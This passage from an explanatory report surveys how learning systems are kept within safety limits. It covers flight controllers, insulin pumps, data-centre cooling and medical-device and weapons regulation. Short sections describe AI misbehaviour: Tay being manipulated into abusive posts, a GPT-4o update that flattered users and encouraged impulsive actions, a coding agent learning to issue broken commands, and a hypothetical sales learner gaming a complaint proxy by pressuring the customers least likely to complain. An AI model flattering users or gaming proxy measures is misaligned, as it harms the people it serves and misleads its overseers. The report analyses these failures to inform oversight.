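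The limiter also had to let the networks make large corrections after real damage, so the engineers kept the window nearly still before a failure and let it drift much faster afterwards. In pitch, the permitted drift rose from 1 to 50 and then 90 degrees per second cubed. They tuned these values separately for each type of simulated failure. That works when the testers know which failure they have caused, but in a real emergency the software would have to identify it. Even with this tuning, the limiter sometimes switched off the learner during simulated manoeuvres when the learner was working properly.

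For the test flights, the software froze one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. Two pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. The table shows their ratings for precise tracking. Both had given a 2 without the failure.

| Position of the frozen surface | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning (pitch / roll) |
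|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| 2 degrees from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| 4 degrees from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

The learner made the aircraft respond faster in pitch. In one case, pitch commands also caused about 30% less unwanted roll. But in two of pilot B's tests, the aircraft began to rock from side to side as the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fell out of step. The pilots were also learning. Pilot A's rating for the first failure improved from 5 to 3 between two flights without help from the networks, which left the networks less to improve.

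Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking to one weight in the pitch network, which had learned to respond to roll commands. In their model, increasing one weight in the roll network would have corrected the problem, and the value needed was within the permitted range. That weight didn't change because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even while the aircraft was rocking. The dead zone thus prevented the system from correcting a fault that its own learning had introduced. The limit on weight size may also have held back the improvement in pitch, because an important weight in the pitch network reached its maximum.

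A smaller dead zone would have let the networks respond to the rocking but would also have made them more sensitive to small errors. NASA later tested a redesigned controller and reported significantly better performance.

Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes a different test, in which the software made the aircraft less stable in pitch and learning improved its stability. The test was milder than planned because the real aircraft was more stable than the model predicted. In summary slides on the programme, Bosworth reports that the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs. The flights therefore don't show how well the floating limiter would have handled a real fault in the networks, and the evidence for that comes from simulation.

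### Insulin pumps

Commercial insulin pumps resemble the controller with the single parameter θ. The Omnipod 5, for example, is a disposable pump that a patient replaces about every three days. With each replacement, the system re-estimates the patient's insulin needs from the amounts it recently delivered. It then adjusts the dose every five minutes in response to a glucose sensor.

The adjustment algorithm and the range of glucose targets are fixed, and patients and their doctors set a maximum for each mealtime dose. If the sensor stops sending data, the pump delivers a steady background rate no higher than the patient's doctor approved. Another system, Control-IQ, can give at most one automatic correction dose an hour, of up to 6 units.

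In the main Omnipod 5 trial, 112 children and 129 adults used the system for three months after two weeks of their usual treatment. The share of time with glucose in the target range (70 to 180 mg/dl) rose by 15.6 percentage points in children and 9.3 points in adults. The median share of time below 70 mg/dl fell from 2.0% to 1.1% in adults and hardly changed in children. Three patients had severe hypoglycaemia, which the researchers did not attribute to a system malfunction. The trial had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention patients receive in a study.

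Control-IQ has stronger evidence, from a six-month randomised trial with 168 patients. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the system and stayed at 59% in the control group, which used a sensor and a pump without automatic control. Control-IQ users also spent slightly less time below 70 mg/dl, and no one in either group had severe hypoglycaemia.

These results support the combination of a sensor, automatic dosing and fixed limits. They can't show how much the limits contributed, because no group used the same algorithm without them, and such a test would be hard to justify. They also provide little evidence about learning over many years. In the four-year study by Royston and colleagues, time in range fell while the algorithm kept adapting.

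A maximum dose can't prevent an overdose that falls below it. In a 2023 recall, the maker of the Omnipod 5 insulin pump warned users of its Android app about a fault in the screen for changing a mealtime dose. The app ignored a decimal point typed as the first character, so someone who entered ".5" could receive 5 units. A maximum of 10 units would not block that dose, because it blocks only doses that would be too large in any situation, and 5 units is a normal dose for a meal.

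The other recall, in 2024, concerned an iPhone app for Tandem's t:slim X2 pump, which runs Control-IQ. The app could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down, and the US Food and Drug Administration reported 224 injuries. An upper limit on doses does not protect a patient when the pump stops delivering insulin. Learning caused neither fault, but both arose in parts of the system that a learner and its limits depend on.

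### Data-centre cooling

Google began using machine learning from DeepMind to cool its data centres in 2016. At first the software only made recommendations, which human operators carried out. In 2018, DeepMind described a version that controlled the cooling equipment directly. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use. The system chose the settings that would save the most energy within safety constraints. The networks made better predictions as they trained on more data.

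The data centre used run-time assurance. Its operators defined the constraints, and its local control system checked every instruction against them before carrying it out. The learner also rejected any action whose outcome it couldn't predict with enough confidence. If something went wrong, control passed to the conventional rules that the data centre had been using before the learner was installed, and operators could take over at any time.

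DeepMind reported that energy savings grew from about 12% at the launch of automatic control to about 30% some months later. These savings were measured against the data centres' past performance, so changes other than the new controller may have contributed. The operators had limited the system to a narrower range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability. A similar learning controller later saved 9% and 13% in two commercial buildings, according to a 2022 account. The buildings and equipment were different, so the smaller figures don't mean that the method had become less effective.

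The constraints are sensibly designed, but the published savings don't measure how much protection they gave. Measuring that would require knowing how often the local system rejected an instruction or took back control, and what would have happened if it hadn't.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay was supposed to learn from its conversations. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

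Microsoft had built filters into Tay and tested it with various groups of users. It also had experience with a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which it said had about 40 million users. In its apology, the company said a group of people had launched a coordinated attack on a weakness it had overlooked. Tay would repeat messages on request, and some of its worst posts were other people's words repeated this way. It is unclear from the public record how many of the others came from learning.

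The filters clearly failed. They blocked some known kinds of abuse but were never a complete description of acceptable behaviour, so they let through anything nobody had thought of. The experience with XiaoIce came from different users on a different network, so it was weak evidence about what Tay would encounter on Twitter. The only fallback was to switch Tay off, which was easy because nobody depended on it, but this happened after the messages had spread.

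### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated the model periodically, so it didn't learn continuously from its users. But user feedback did influence the training for this update, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The new model flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

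OpenAI relied on checks before release to limit changes to its model. Automated tests gave good results, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for flattery and decided to release the model. It later called that decision wrong and said it would treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

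In its analysis, OpenAI said the new reward had probably weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery. The user trial had the same bias as the new reward. If people tend to approve of answers that flatter them, both training on approval and testing for approval will favour a flattering model. A staged release, too, can only catch faults that its measurements detect.

Unlike Tay, GPT-4o had a previous version available to roll back to. The rollback limited the harm to a few days, but it depended on people noticing a change that no automatic monitor had flagged.

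### Cursor's retrained models

Cursor updates Tab, its code-completion model, with data on which suggestions programmers accept. In 2025, the company reported that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update took one and a half to two hours. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day at the time.

The rewards for accepted and rejected suggestions, described earlier, are fixed during training. They define what the model should aim for but don't rule anything out, so they aren't a safety limit. The more important protection is that a suggestion does nothing until a programmer accepts it.

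Cursor reported that a new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and that users accepted suggestions at a 28% higher rate. Part of that increase may come from the model making no suggestion when its confidence was low, which the reward encourages. The figures also don't measure whether the accepted code was correct or secure. The model receives the same reward when a programmer accepts code with a hidden flaw as when the accepted code is good.

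Composer, the company's coding agent, can do more work before anyone checks it. Composer once learned to issue broken commands. Its release tests would stop a model that had learned to do this only if they counted broken commands as failures.

### An agent system with human approval

Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, describe a group of language-model agents that learns through written lessons. After a task, the system can turn reviews and rule violations into proposed hints, patches and instructions for later work, but a person has to approve each one before the agents may reuse it. The approval step is fixed, and so is a rule that agents can't declare their own work finished. A separate verifier decides whether the work is finished, and it can't change the work it checks.

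Requiring people to approve lessons would address the problem Shao and colleagues found, in which a coding agent's own notes weakened its refusals. But Nguyen and Tran report no results about the lessons, such as how many were approved or rejected, or whether the approved ones helped.

The paper's data cover finished tasks. The verifier accepted 1,791 of the 1,800 completion claims with a recorded outcome, or 99.5%. Almost all of these came from artificial tests or other non-production sessions. Only 17 of the 1,801 recorded checks came from production, and the verifier blocked 8 of those 17. The paper doesn't establish whether those decisions were right.

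The researchers also tried an automatic checker that could flag risky claims but not block them. It flagged 518 claims, of which only two were really blocked cases. People reviewing lessons with a similar rate of false alarms would look at about 260 for each real problem and might soon stop reading carefully. Nguyen and Tran present their work as an auditable architecture and don't claim that it is safe or that it improves results.

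### Comparing the cases

The physical systems have limits on quantities that instruments can measure, such as acceleration, glucose or server-room temperature. Most also have a fallback that people trusted before the learner was added. The F-15 returned to conventional control, the insulin pump returns to an approved background rate, and the data centre returns to its old rules.

Language products mostly lack both a measurable limit on behaviour and a fallback known to be safe. Flattery has no agreed unit of measurement, and a filter for offensive words is only a rough substitute for a limit on offence. The previous version of GPT-4o was a usable fallback, but nobody had shown it to be safe in the way a certified flight controller has been. A programmer's ability to reject a suggestion is a better safeguard, though it depends on the programmer spotting the error.

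Measurable limits and a fallback don't guarantee that an adaptive system is safe. The X-15 had both, but its permitted gains weren't safe at every altitude, and the pilot had to switch to the fallback himself during an emergency. The F-15's limiter switched automatically, so the pilot didn't have to.

The learning components of the physical systems were also far simpler. The X-15 adjusted three gains and the F-15 adjusted 23 weights, so engineers could trace a fault to a single number. Cooling is a partial exception because it uses larger networks, but they still only choose settings for known equipment. The physical systems' better record may therefore be due as much to how little they learn as to their limits.

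These cases are also a selected sample. Investigators studied the X-15 in detail because a pilot died, and OpenAI explained its update after users complained in public. Google and Cursor chose which results to announce. Faults that a limit stopped without attracting attention and faults that nobody noticed are probably missing from the public record. Without counts of both, the cases can illustrate how limits succeed or fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

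## What regulators allow to change after approval

Makers of an adaptive system that could kill someone usually need a regulator's approval before they put it into use. Regulators have traditionally approved finished products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a significant change. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt.

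A device with a locked algorithm can still adapt by following a fixed rule. The Omnipod 5 insulin pump, for example, uses such a rule to re-estimate its user's insulin needs. The FDA reviewed that rule as part of the product, so the pump can update its estimate without new permission. Whether learning counts as a change to a device therefore depends on what the regulator approved.

### The US change control plan

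A manufacturer applying for permission to sell a device can also request permission to make certain later changes by including an optional predetermined change control plan. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress has since written it into law for all types of device.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for an AI device have three parts. The current version, reissued in August 2025, recommends the same three. The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks set in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

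If the maker of the insulin controller wanted to retrain the formula that suggests a starting value of θ for new patients, the description would include that change. The protocol might require a test on 500 patients whose data were not used in training, and allow release only if their glucose was below 70 mg/dl less than 2% of the time. The impact assessment might cover whether the new formula could do worse for children, and whether it would still work after a planned change of glucose sensor.

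The FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for updating a device include only a few changes, each specific enough to test. All must keep the device within its intended use. The guidance is only advice, but manufacturers have to follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA will generally regard the device as adulterated and misbranded, and may seize it. If the two sides can't agree on a plan, the FDA may authorise the device without one.

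### Two questions for each change

Before releasing a change, the manufacturer must check that the plan lists it and that the work followed the methods and met the standards in the protocol. If so, the manufacturer records the change and releases it without a new application. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply, and they usually require a new application.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an imaging system that is packaged with an imaging drug and highlights possible cancers in real time. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster, with no upper limit on speed, as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers the system highlights) and specificity (the share of harmless areas it leaves alone) stay above set levels. In the example, the retrained software processes images 20% faster and its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original's, so the manufacturer may release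 it.

The manufacturer then wants to sell a version for a different dose of the drug. The plan doesn't mention this, and a new dose could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so the manufacturer has to apply again, however well the new version does in tests. It also has to apply again if it wants to use data from patients outside the population for which the FDA authorised the system.

The protection the accuracy condition gives depends on the size of the test. If the true sensitivity is 90%, a test with 200 cancers measures it to within about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Measuring it to within 2 points takes about 860 cancers. A rule that blocked a release only when the test detected a significant loss would favor manufacturers that ran small tests, which are more likely to miss a real loss. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer has to show equivalence, so a test too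 small to show it counts as a failure.

The guidance contains five other hypothetical devices.

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity close to the original's | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Analysis of skin lesions | Use on phones with good enough cameras | Use with heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients |
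| Advice on ventilator settings | Retraining for a subgroup of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Help with shoulder ultrasound | More accurate detection of abnormalities | Claiming better performance in a subset of children |
| Check of feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs |

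The plan for the ventilator software listed the retraining, but the software fails on the second question because the manufacturer couldn't carry out the test it had promised. Retraining the alarm model gave it an unplanned ability to detect trouble in advance, and its plan contained no method for testing such predictions.

### Updates that software makes by itself

In these examples, the manufacturer retrains and tests a model before releasing it. A plan can also let software change itself. In a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), an official confirmed that the guidance covers devices that learn continuously. The FDA advises manufacturers to set "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates, but it presents this as a way to help its reviewers and doesn't specify what the boundaries should restrict. They could limit parameters, behaviour or the size of each update.

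The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where authorities from several countries coordinate their rules, recommends boundaries for every change in a plan, automatic or not. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) sets out five principles. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence and transparent, and it should cover the product's whole life. A plan should also include a way to block the release of any change that misses its pass mark. The principles aren't binding, and each country decides which changes are acceptable.

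Automatic updates rely more heavily on that mechanism because they can be frequent. Suppose a release test passes 5% of the versions that are too inaccurate. If the software produces one such version in a year, the chance that it passes is 5%, but if it produces one every week, the chance that at least one passes during the year is 93%. The FDA's questions for manufacturers include whether they will have a way to roll back an update.

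A plan should also state whether every copy of the device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. Local adaptation can suit patients better, but it is harder to supervise. If the copies in 300 hospitals learn separately, there are 300 versions to test, and good results in one hospital are weaker evidence about the others. IMDRF warns that local and global changes may interact, and that some countries may not allow changes for a single hospital or patient.

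In the FDA's alarm example, the manufacturer compares each new version's sensitivity with that of the original device. This fixed reference point keeps small losses from adding up over many updates.

US law applies a similar rule to competitors. Most manufacturers bring a device to market by showing it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device changed under a plan, the new device has to match the version from before those changes. But once the FDA clears a changed version in a later application, that version can serve as the reference, so the standard can still drift from one clearance to the next.

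### How many plans exist

Of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, as Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues found in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (2026). The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023. For 72% of the plans, the public record mentioned a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

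Predetermined change control plans are becoming more common in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 34 radiology AI devices with such plans by April 2026, including 22 that the FDA cleared in 2025. Their public summaries averaged 5 out of 8 for completeness. None described continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would lead to retraining. Manufacturers may have given the FDA those details in confidence, but hospitals can't check them.

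These totals don't show how many plans allow automatic or local learning. Most of the planned changes in radiology concern retraining, compatibility with other equipment and improvements to the algorithm. A manufacturer can make all of these changes without the device in the hospital changing between releases.

An update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, followed this pattern. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also checked that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients. They replaced one locked model with another, so the device did not learn while in use.

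*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues think the low number of plans may be a missed opportunity to improve devices. Counting plans can't establish this. The FDA accepts the manufacturer's tests in advance when it authorises a plan, but only results from before and after the updates could show whether patients benefited. Manufacturers may also have good reasons to do without a plan. IMDRF notes that preparing one takes time and can delay a product's launch, and suggests that a manufacturer could wait and submit the plan with its first change.

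### Generative AI devices

A plan assumes that the manufacturer decides when its device changes. This may not be true of a device built on another company's language model, because that company can update the model. The device's behaviour can also change when someone edits its instructions or the documents it searches, even if the model stays the same.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It contains 26 questions, and the FDA accepted comments until 19 October. The paper doesn't change the rules. The law firm Katten, in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, lists continuous learning in deployed devices among the monitoring problems the FDA's paper covers.

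Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options the FDA is considering for regulating changes to these devices. Depending on the change, a manufacturer might only have to record it internally, or might need the FDA's permission first. Change control plans could cover some changes that manufacturers can anticipate. The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect changes in another company's model that affect their own device.

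The most far-reaching question is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty when it authorises a device in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat standard tests at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of the device's answers, and watch for declining performance. Before release, it might run the device alongside normal care without letting it affect any patient.

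Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out a gap in the existing quality rules, which require new checks after release when a device's design changes. A generative device may drift without any identifiable change, so nothing would trigger a check. She also objects that the FDA hasn't explained how a manufacturer should specify what such a device is supposed to do. Without a specification, the manufacturer can't derive a pass mark, so periodic testing can't show whether the device is still acceptable.

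Lenz adds that the FDA has offered in earlier guidance to accept less certainty before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. The new monitoring duties may also require powers that the agency doesn't have.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning after sale. If a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, a check of whether the system meets the legal requirements. But a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment.

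*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed this description has to be. One provider might write only that the model will improve with new data, which gives an assessor no limit to check. Another might set limits by stating which parameters can change, by how much and after which tests.

Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. For example, software might tell a hospital which X-rays a radiologist should read first. If radiologists look harder at the images it selects, they will find more in them, and software that learns from their findings will become more confident in its choices. This requirement doesn't limit how far learning may change the system.

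These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. As Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) explain in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the European Commission may also relax the Act's requirements where the rules for a product already give equivalent protection.

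Medical devices must also comply with a separate regulation. Freyer and colleagues report that the cost of reassessing an update often leads manufacturers to sell devices with a static model. In December 2025, the Commission proposed adding change control plans to that regulation, and legislators were still considering the proposal in August 2026.

Freyer and colleagues welcome the plans but think they leave the main problem unsolved. (Cobbaert works for Philips, which makes medical devices.) A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can predict when applying for approval, so it doesn't suit a diagnostic model that keeps learning from new cases, or an agent that consults a database whose contents change. The reform would also create regulatory sandboxes, in which manufacturers and authorities could test adaptive algorithms under agreed conditions. Each sandbox is temporary and covers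 one project, so a successful trial wouldn't allow the manufacturer to sell the device widely.

### Aircraft

Aviation authorities have been more cautious. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that learn offline and are frozen by the time of approval. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, set the same limit for their first joint standard on machine learning. In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguished "learned" AI, which is static, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation.

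Under the offline approach, each retrained model is a new version that the authority can examine. This fits the approval process for flight software, which requires evidence about the exact program on board. A network that learns in flight has no final version to test. NASA's F-15 flew with such networks, but it was a research aircraft with test pilots and a conventional controller to fall back on.

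A regulator could approve the safety layer around a learning system instead of the learner itself. The industry standard ASTM F3269 covers safety layers in which a monitor can switch to a trusted backup during flight. The regulator would then need strong evidence about the monitor and the backup, but less about the learner. Someone would still have to show that the learner can't cause harm in ways the monitor doesn't check.

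### Weapons that learn in the field

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member countries to review every new weapon before using it, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Only a handful of countries are known to carry out such reviews. One of them is the United States, which has not joined the protocol.

A weapon that learns in the field may behave differently from the one its reviewers examined. To approve it only once, they would have to anticipate everything it might encounter, what it might learn from it, and whether its resulting behavior would be lawful. This is probably impossible unless the designers restrict its learning very tightly.

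Many legal experts therefore favour repeated reviews after deployment. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers that Article 36 covers existing weapons if someone alters their function, and this could extend to a weapon that alters itself. The main objection is that the duty is meant to prevent unlawful attacks, and a weapon that learns something unlawful a week after a review may kill civilians before the next one.

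Supporters can answer this objection by having each review cover both how the weapon behaves now and anything it could learn before the next review. This is possible only if learning between reviews is limited, for example by capping the size of each update.

Lawyers have also suggested distinguishing between getting better at an approved task and acquiring new behaviour. A weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target would need no new review, as long as the improvement doesn't increase the risk of an unlawful attack. A weapon that learns to fire when civilians are closer than the first review assumed would need a new review, even if it hit more of its targets. Weapons would be allowed to learn to recognise civilians more reliably, but not to relax a limit based on the law.

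The distinction makes sense in principle, but applying it requires measuring the risk to civilians. Aiming ahead of a target could itself endanger people further along the road. It is also unsettled how certain a machine has to be that a target is lawful. An international tribunal has required "reasonable belief" from human attackers, while some armed forces require "reasonable certainty", and it isn't obvious how to apply either standard to software.

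If every weapon learns from its own experience, reviewers may have to examine each one separately, possibly during a war. A weapon could report changes that call for a review, but the armed forces would then depend on its software to detect which changes matter legally.

### A product, a list of changes or a process

Approving a fixed product gives every hospital the same tested version and lets investigators reproduce a fault after an accident. But a fixed product can become unsafe without any change that would trigger a new review, as the rising insulin needs of the patients studied by Royston and colleagues show.

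Approving a list of changes in advance keeps most of the advantages of testing and removes much of the delay. A manufacturer that wants to retrain its model four times a year can't easily wait months for permission each time. The authority also sees the pass marks before the manufacturer knows the results, which makes it harder for the manufacturer to choose a test that the new model happens to pass. But the manufacturer has to foresee each change. IMDRF expects that revising a plan will usually need a new authorisation, so a manufacturer that guesses wrong may save little time.

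With a process of change, the authority approves how a system learns, including the data it may use, the limits on each update, the monitoring and the fallback. This can handle needs that nobody predicted, such as those of an unusual patient. Insulin pumps already come close to this approach, and trials of their automatic dosing had good results. But they adapt only a few numbers, and a sensor shows the effect on glucose within hours. For a large neural network, the authority would need some other reason to believe every permitted update is acceptable. The certified boxes described earlier could provide one, but not yet for an entire large network.

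Approving a process also makes safety depend more on what the manufacturer does later. The manufacturer would have to notice a decline in performance, report it and perhaps withdraw a product that is still selling well. A regulator that relies on the manufacturer to do this needs access to the monitoring data and the power to stop the updates.

One device can combine all these forms of approval. For the insulin controller, an authority could let θ adapt after each meal within a fixed range and let the company retrain the formula that sets θ's starting value under a change control plan. A switch to a faster-acting insulin would need a new application.

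## Arguments about whether a safety envelope can be specified

Any form of approval requires someone to first state where acceptable behaviour ends. This is fairly easy for blood glucose, because doctors agree that a level below 70 mg/dl is dangerous and a sensor can measure it. Critics doubt that designers can do the same for harms that are harder to measure, or for conditions they have never encountered.

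### Harms that nobody can measure directly

Many harms have no agreed measurement, so designers limit a proxy, which is something measurable that usually goes along with the harm. Consider a sales assistant that learns from its phone calls. The company doesn't want it to pressure people into purchases they will regret, but it has no instrument for pressure, so it limits complaints to 1% of calls. Suppose that half the customers complain about 10% of the calls in which the assistant pressures them, while the other half, who are perhaps older or less sure of their rights, complain about only 1%. Nobody complains about other calls. (These numbers are invented.)

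If the assistant pressured both groups equally, it could pressure customers in about 18% of calls before reaching the limit. But if pressure brings in sales, a learner will do better by choosing whom to pressure. It can pressure everyone in the second group, which uses up half the permitted complaints, and use the other half on a tenth of the first group. It then pressures customers in 55% of all calls, three times as many, while complaints stay at 1%. Because of the limit, the harm also falls mostly on the people least likely to complain.

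A safety margin helps little here. Halving the limit to 0.5% reduces the pressured calls only from 55% to 50%, because the learner first stops pressuring the customers who complain most. Margins protect better against random error than against a learner that benefits from the gap between the proxy and the harm.

A second measure can do more if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose 30% of pressured customers in each group cancel their purchase within a month, and hardly anyone else does. Limiting these cancellations to 3% of calls then keeps pressured calls to about 10%, whichever group the customers are in. But if the people who never complain also never cancel, the second measure misses the same people as the first. Interviews with randomly chosen customers would be a stronger check, if the assistant can't tell which customers the company will interview.

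Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, recommend combining several proxy measures when there is no correct answer to compare with. These include how stable a system's answers are when someone rewords the question, how well it does on safety-relevant tasks, and how it holds up when people or other AI systems try to make it fail. In their case study, an AI system replaced one of two human reviewers of bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI system and 3.0% with two humans. But two reviewers who share a prejudice against small firms could also agree closely, so this comparison is weak evidence that the scores were right.

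### Limits learned from people

Designers who can't write a limit down may be able to infer it from the behavior of people who already respect it. Suppose an experienced nurse never gives more than 10 units of insulin at once, even when a larger dose would bring glucose closer to its target. The difference between the doses the nurse gave and the doses that would have brought glucose closer to its target is evidence of a limit.

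*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) turns this reasoning into an algorithm for robots. The algorithm needs recordings of an expert doing a task and a reward function that leaves out the limit. It learns how the robot moves from the recordings, then varies the expert's actions slightly and simulates the results. If a simulated path has a higher reward than the expert's, the algorithm treats it as forbidden by the limit, on the assumption that the expert would otherwise have taken it. A neural network is then trained to mark such paths as unsafe and the expert's own as safe. Because the unsafe paths are simulated, the robot never has to do anything unsafe to produce the data.

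The inference is provably valid if the expert took the best permitted path and the simulation is exact. In tests on four simulated mazes, a planner using the learned limits spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for the main rival method, which also needed data from behaviour that might break the limits. Some of the remaining violations came from the planner cutting corners, since it spent up to 6% of its time in forbidden areas even with the true limits. On five simulated robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% relative to the same rival. These are large improvements, but the violation rates are still much too high for a limit meant to prevent injuries.

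The method depends on how well the simulation predicts movements the expert never made, for which it has the least data. It can also infer the wrong limits from what the expert does. If a nurse gives small doses out of habit, the software would learn a limit that doesn't exist, and it would learn to accept risks that a nurse had taken and been lucky with.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, describe a less obvious problem with learning safety limits from recordings of good driving. A good driver never hits a tree and never gets into a position from which hitting it is unavoidable. The recordings contain neither situation, so the software can't tell them apart. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this kind of learning recovers all the states from which failure is inevitable, not only the failure itself.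 When they simulated an agile car and a sluggish one driving around the same obstacle, with about 200 pairs of start and goal positions, the learned forbidden zone was larger for the sluggish car.

A learned limit therefore depends on the machine as well as the tree. If designers transfer the sluggish car's limit to the agile car, the agile car will avoid places it could safely enter. If they transfer the agile car's limit to the sluggish car, the sluggish car has to plan ahead to stay out of the forbidden zone, or it will brake too late, like the vehicle on the wet road. The same problem can arise with a single machine as its brakes wear. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning limits from several different machines and keeping only the states that all of them avoid, which should come close to the tree itself.

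*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) describes an earlier approach that doesn't require a known reward. It summarises each demonstrated behaviour by its averages, such as mean speed and mean distance from other cars, and accepts any behaviour whose averages are a mixture of the demonstrated ones. A version that allows for errors in estimating the averages can be too conservative. Even the ordinary version keeps a learner within the range of what people have already shown it, which is a drawback if the learner is meant to improve on them.

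### Theories that leave something out

Whether people write a limit or software learns it, the limit reflects conditions that somebody has met or imagined. One response is to have software consider many theories of how the world works and act on the most worrying one that is still plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out what this can guarantee.

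Each theory starts with a prior probability, which is updated on data using Bayes' rule to give a posterior probability. The software ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks an action if the probability of harm under any of the kept theories exceeds a threshold.

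Suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the probability of harm from an action under them is 0.1%, 2% and 60%, respectively. With α = 0.05, the software drops the third theory because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1, so the highest remaining estimate is 2%. With α = 0.01, it keeps the third theory, and the highest estimate is 60%.

The theorem requires that

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

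Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories the software has kept. The data don't have to be independent, which matters for a system whose actions affect what it observes.

The weak point is that the guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an essay on this bound, objects that if the true theory is missing, not even an approximate guarantee remains. It also argues that for a system used in open-ended settings, checking that the list contains an adequate model of the world amounts to solving the safety problem itself.

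Bengio and colleagues say that if the true theory is missing from the list and the data are independent, the software converges on whichever theories are closest to the truth. But this closeness is measured over the data as a whole, so it puts no bound on harm, which may depend on a tiny part of the data. For example, suppose every theory on the list assumes that a road's grip never changes, and the road is icy one day in 1,000. The closest theory will fit the 999 ordinary days very well but badly underestimate the danger on the icy one.

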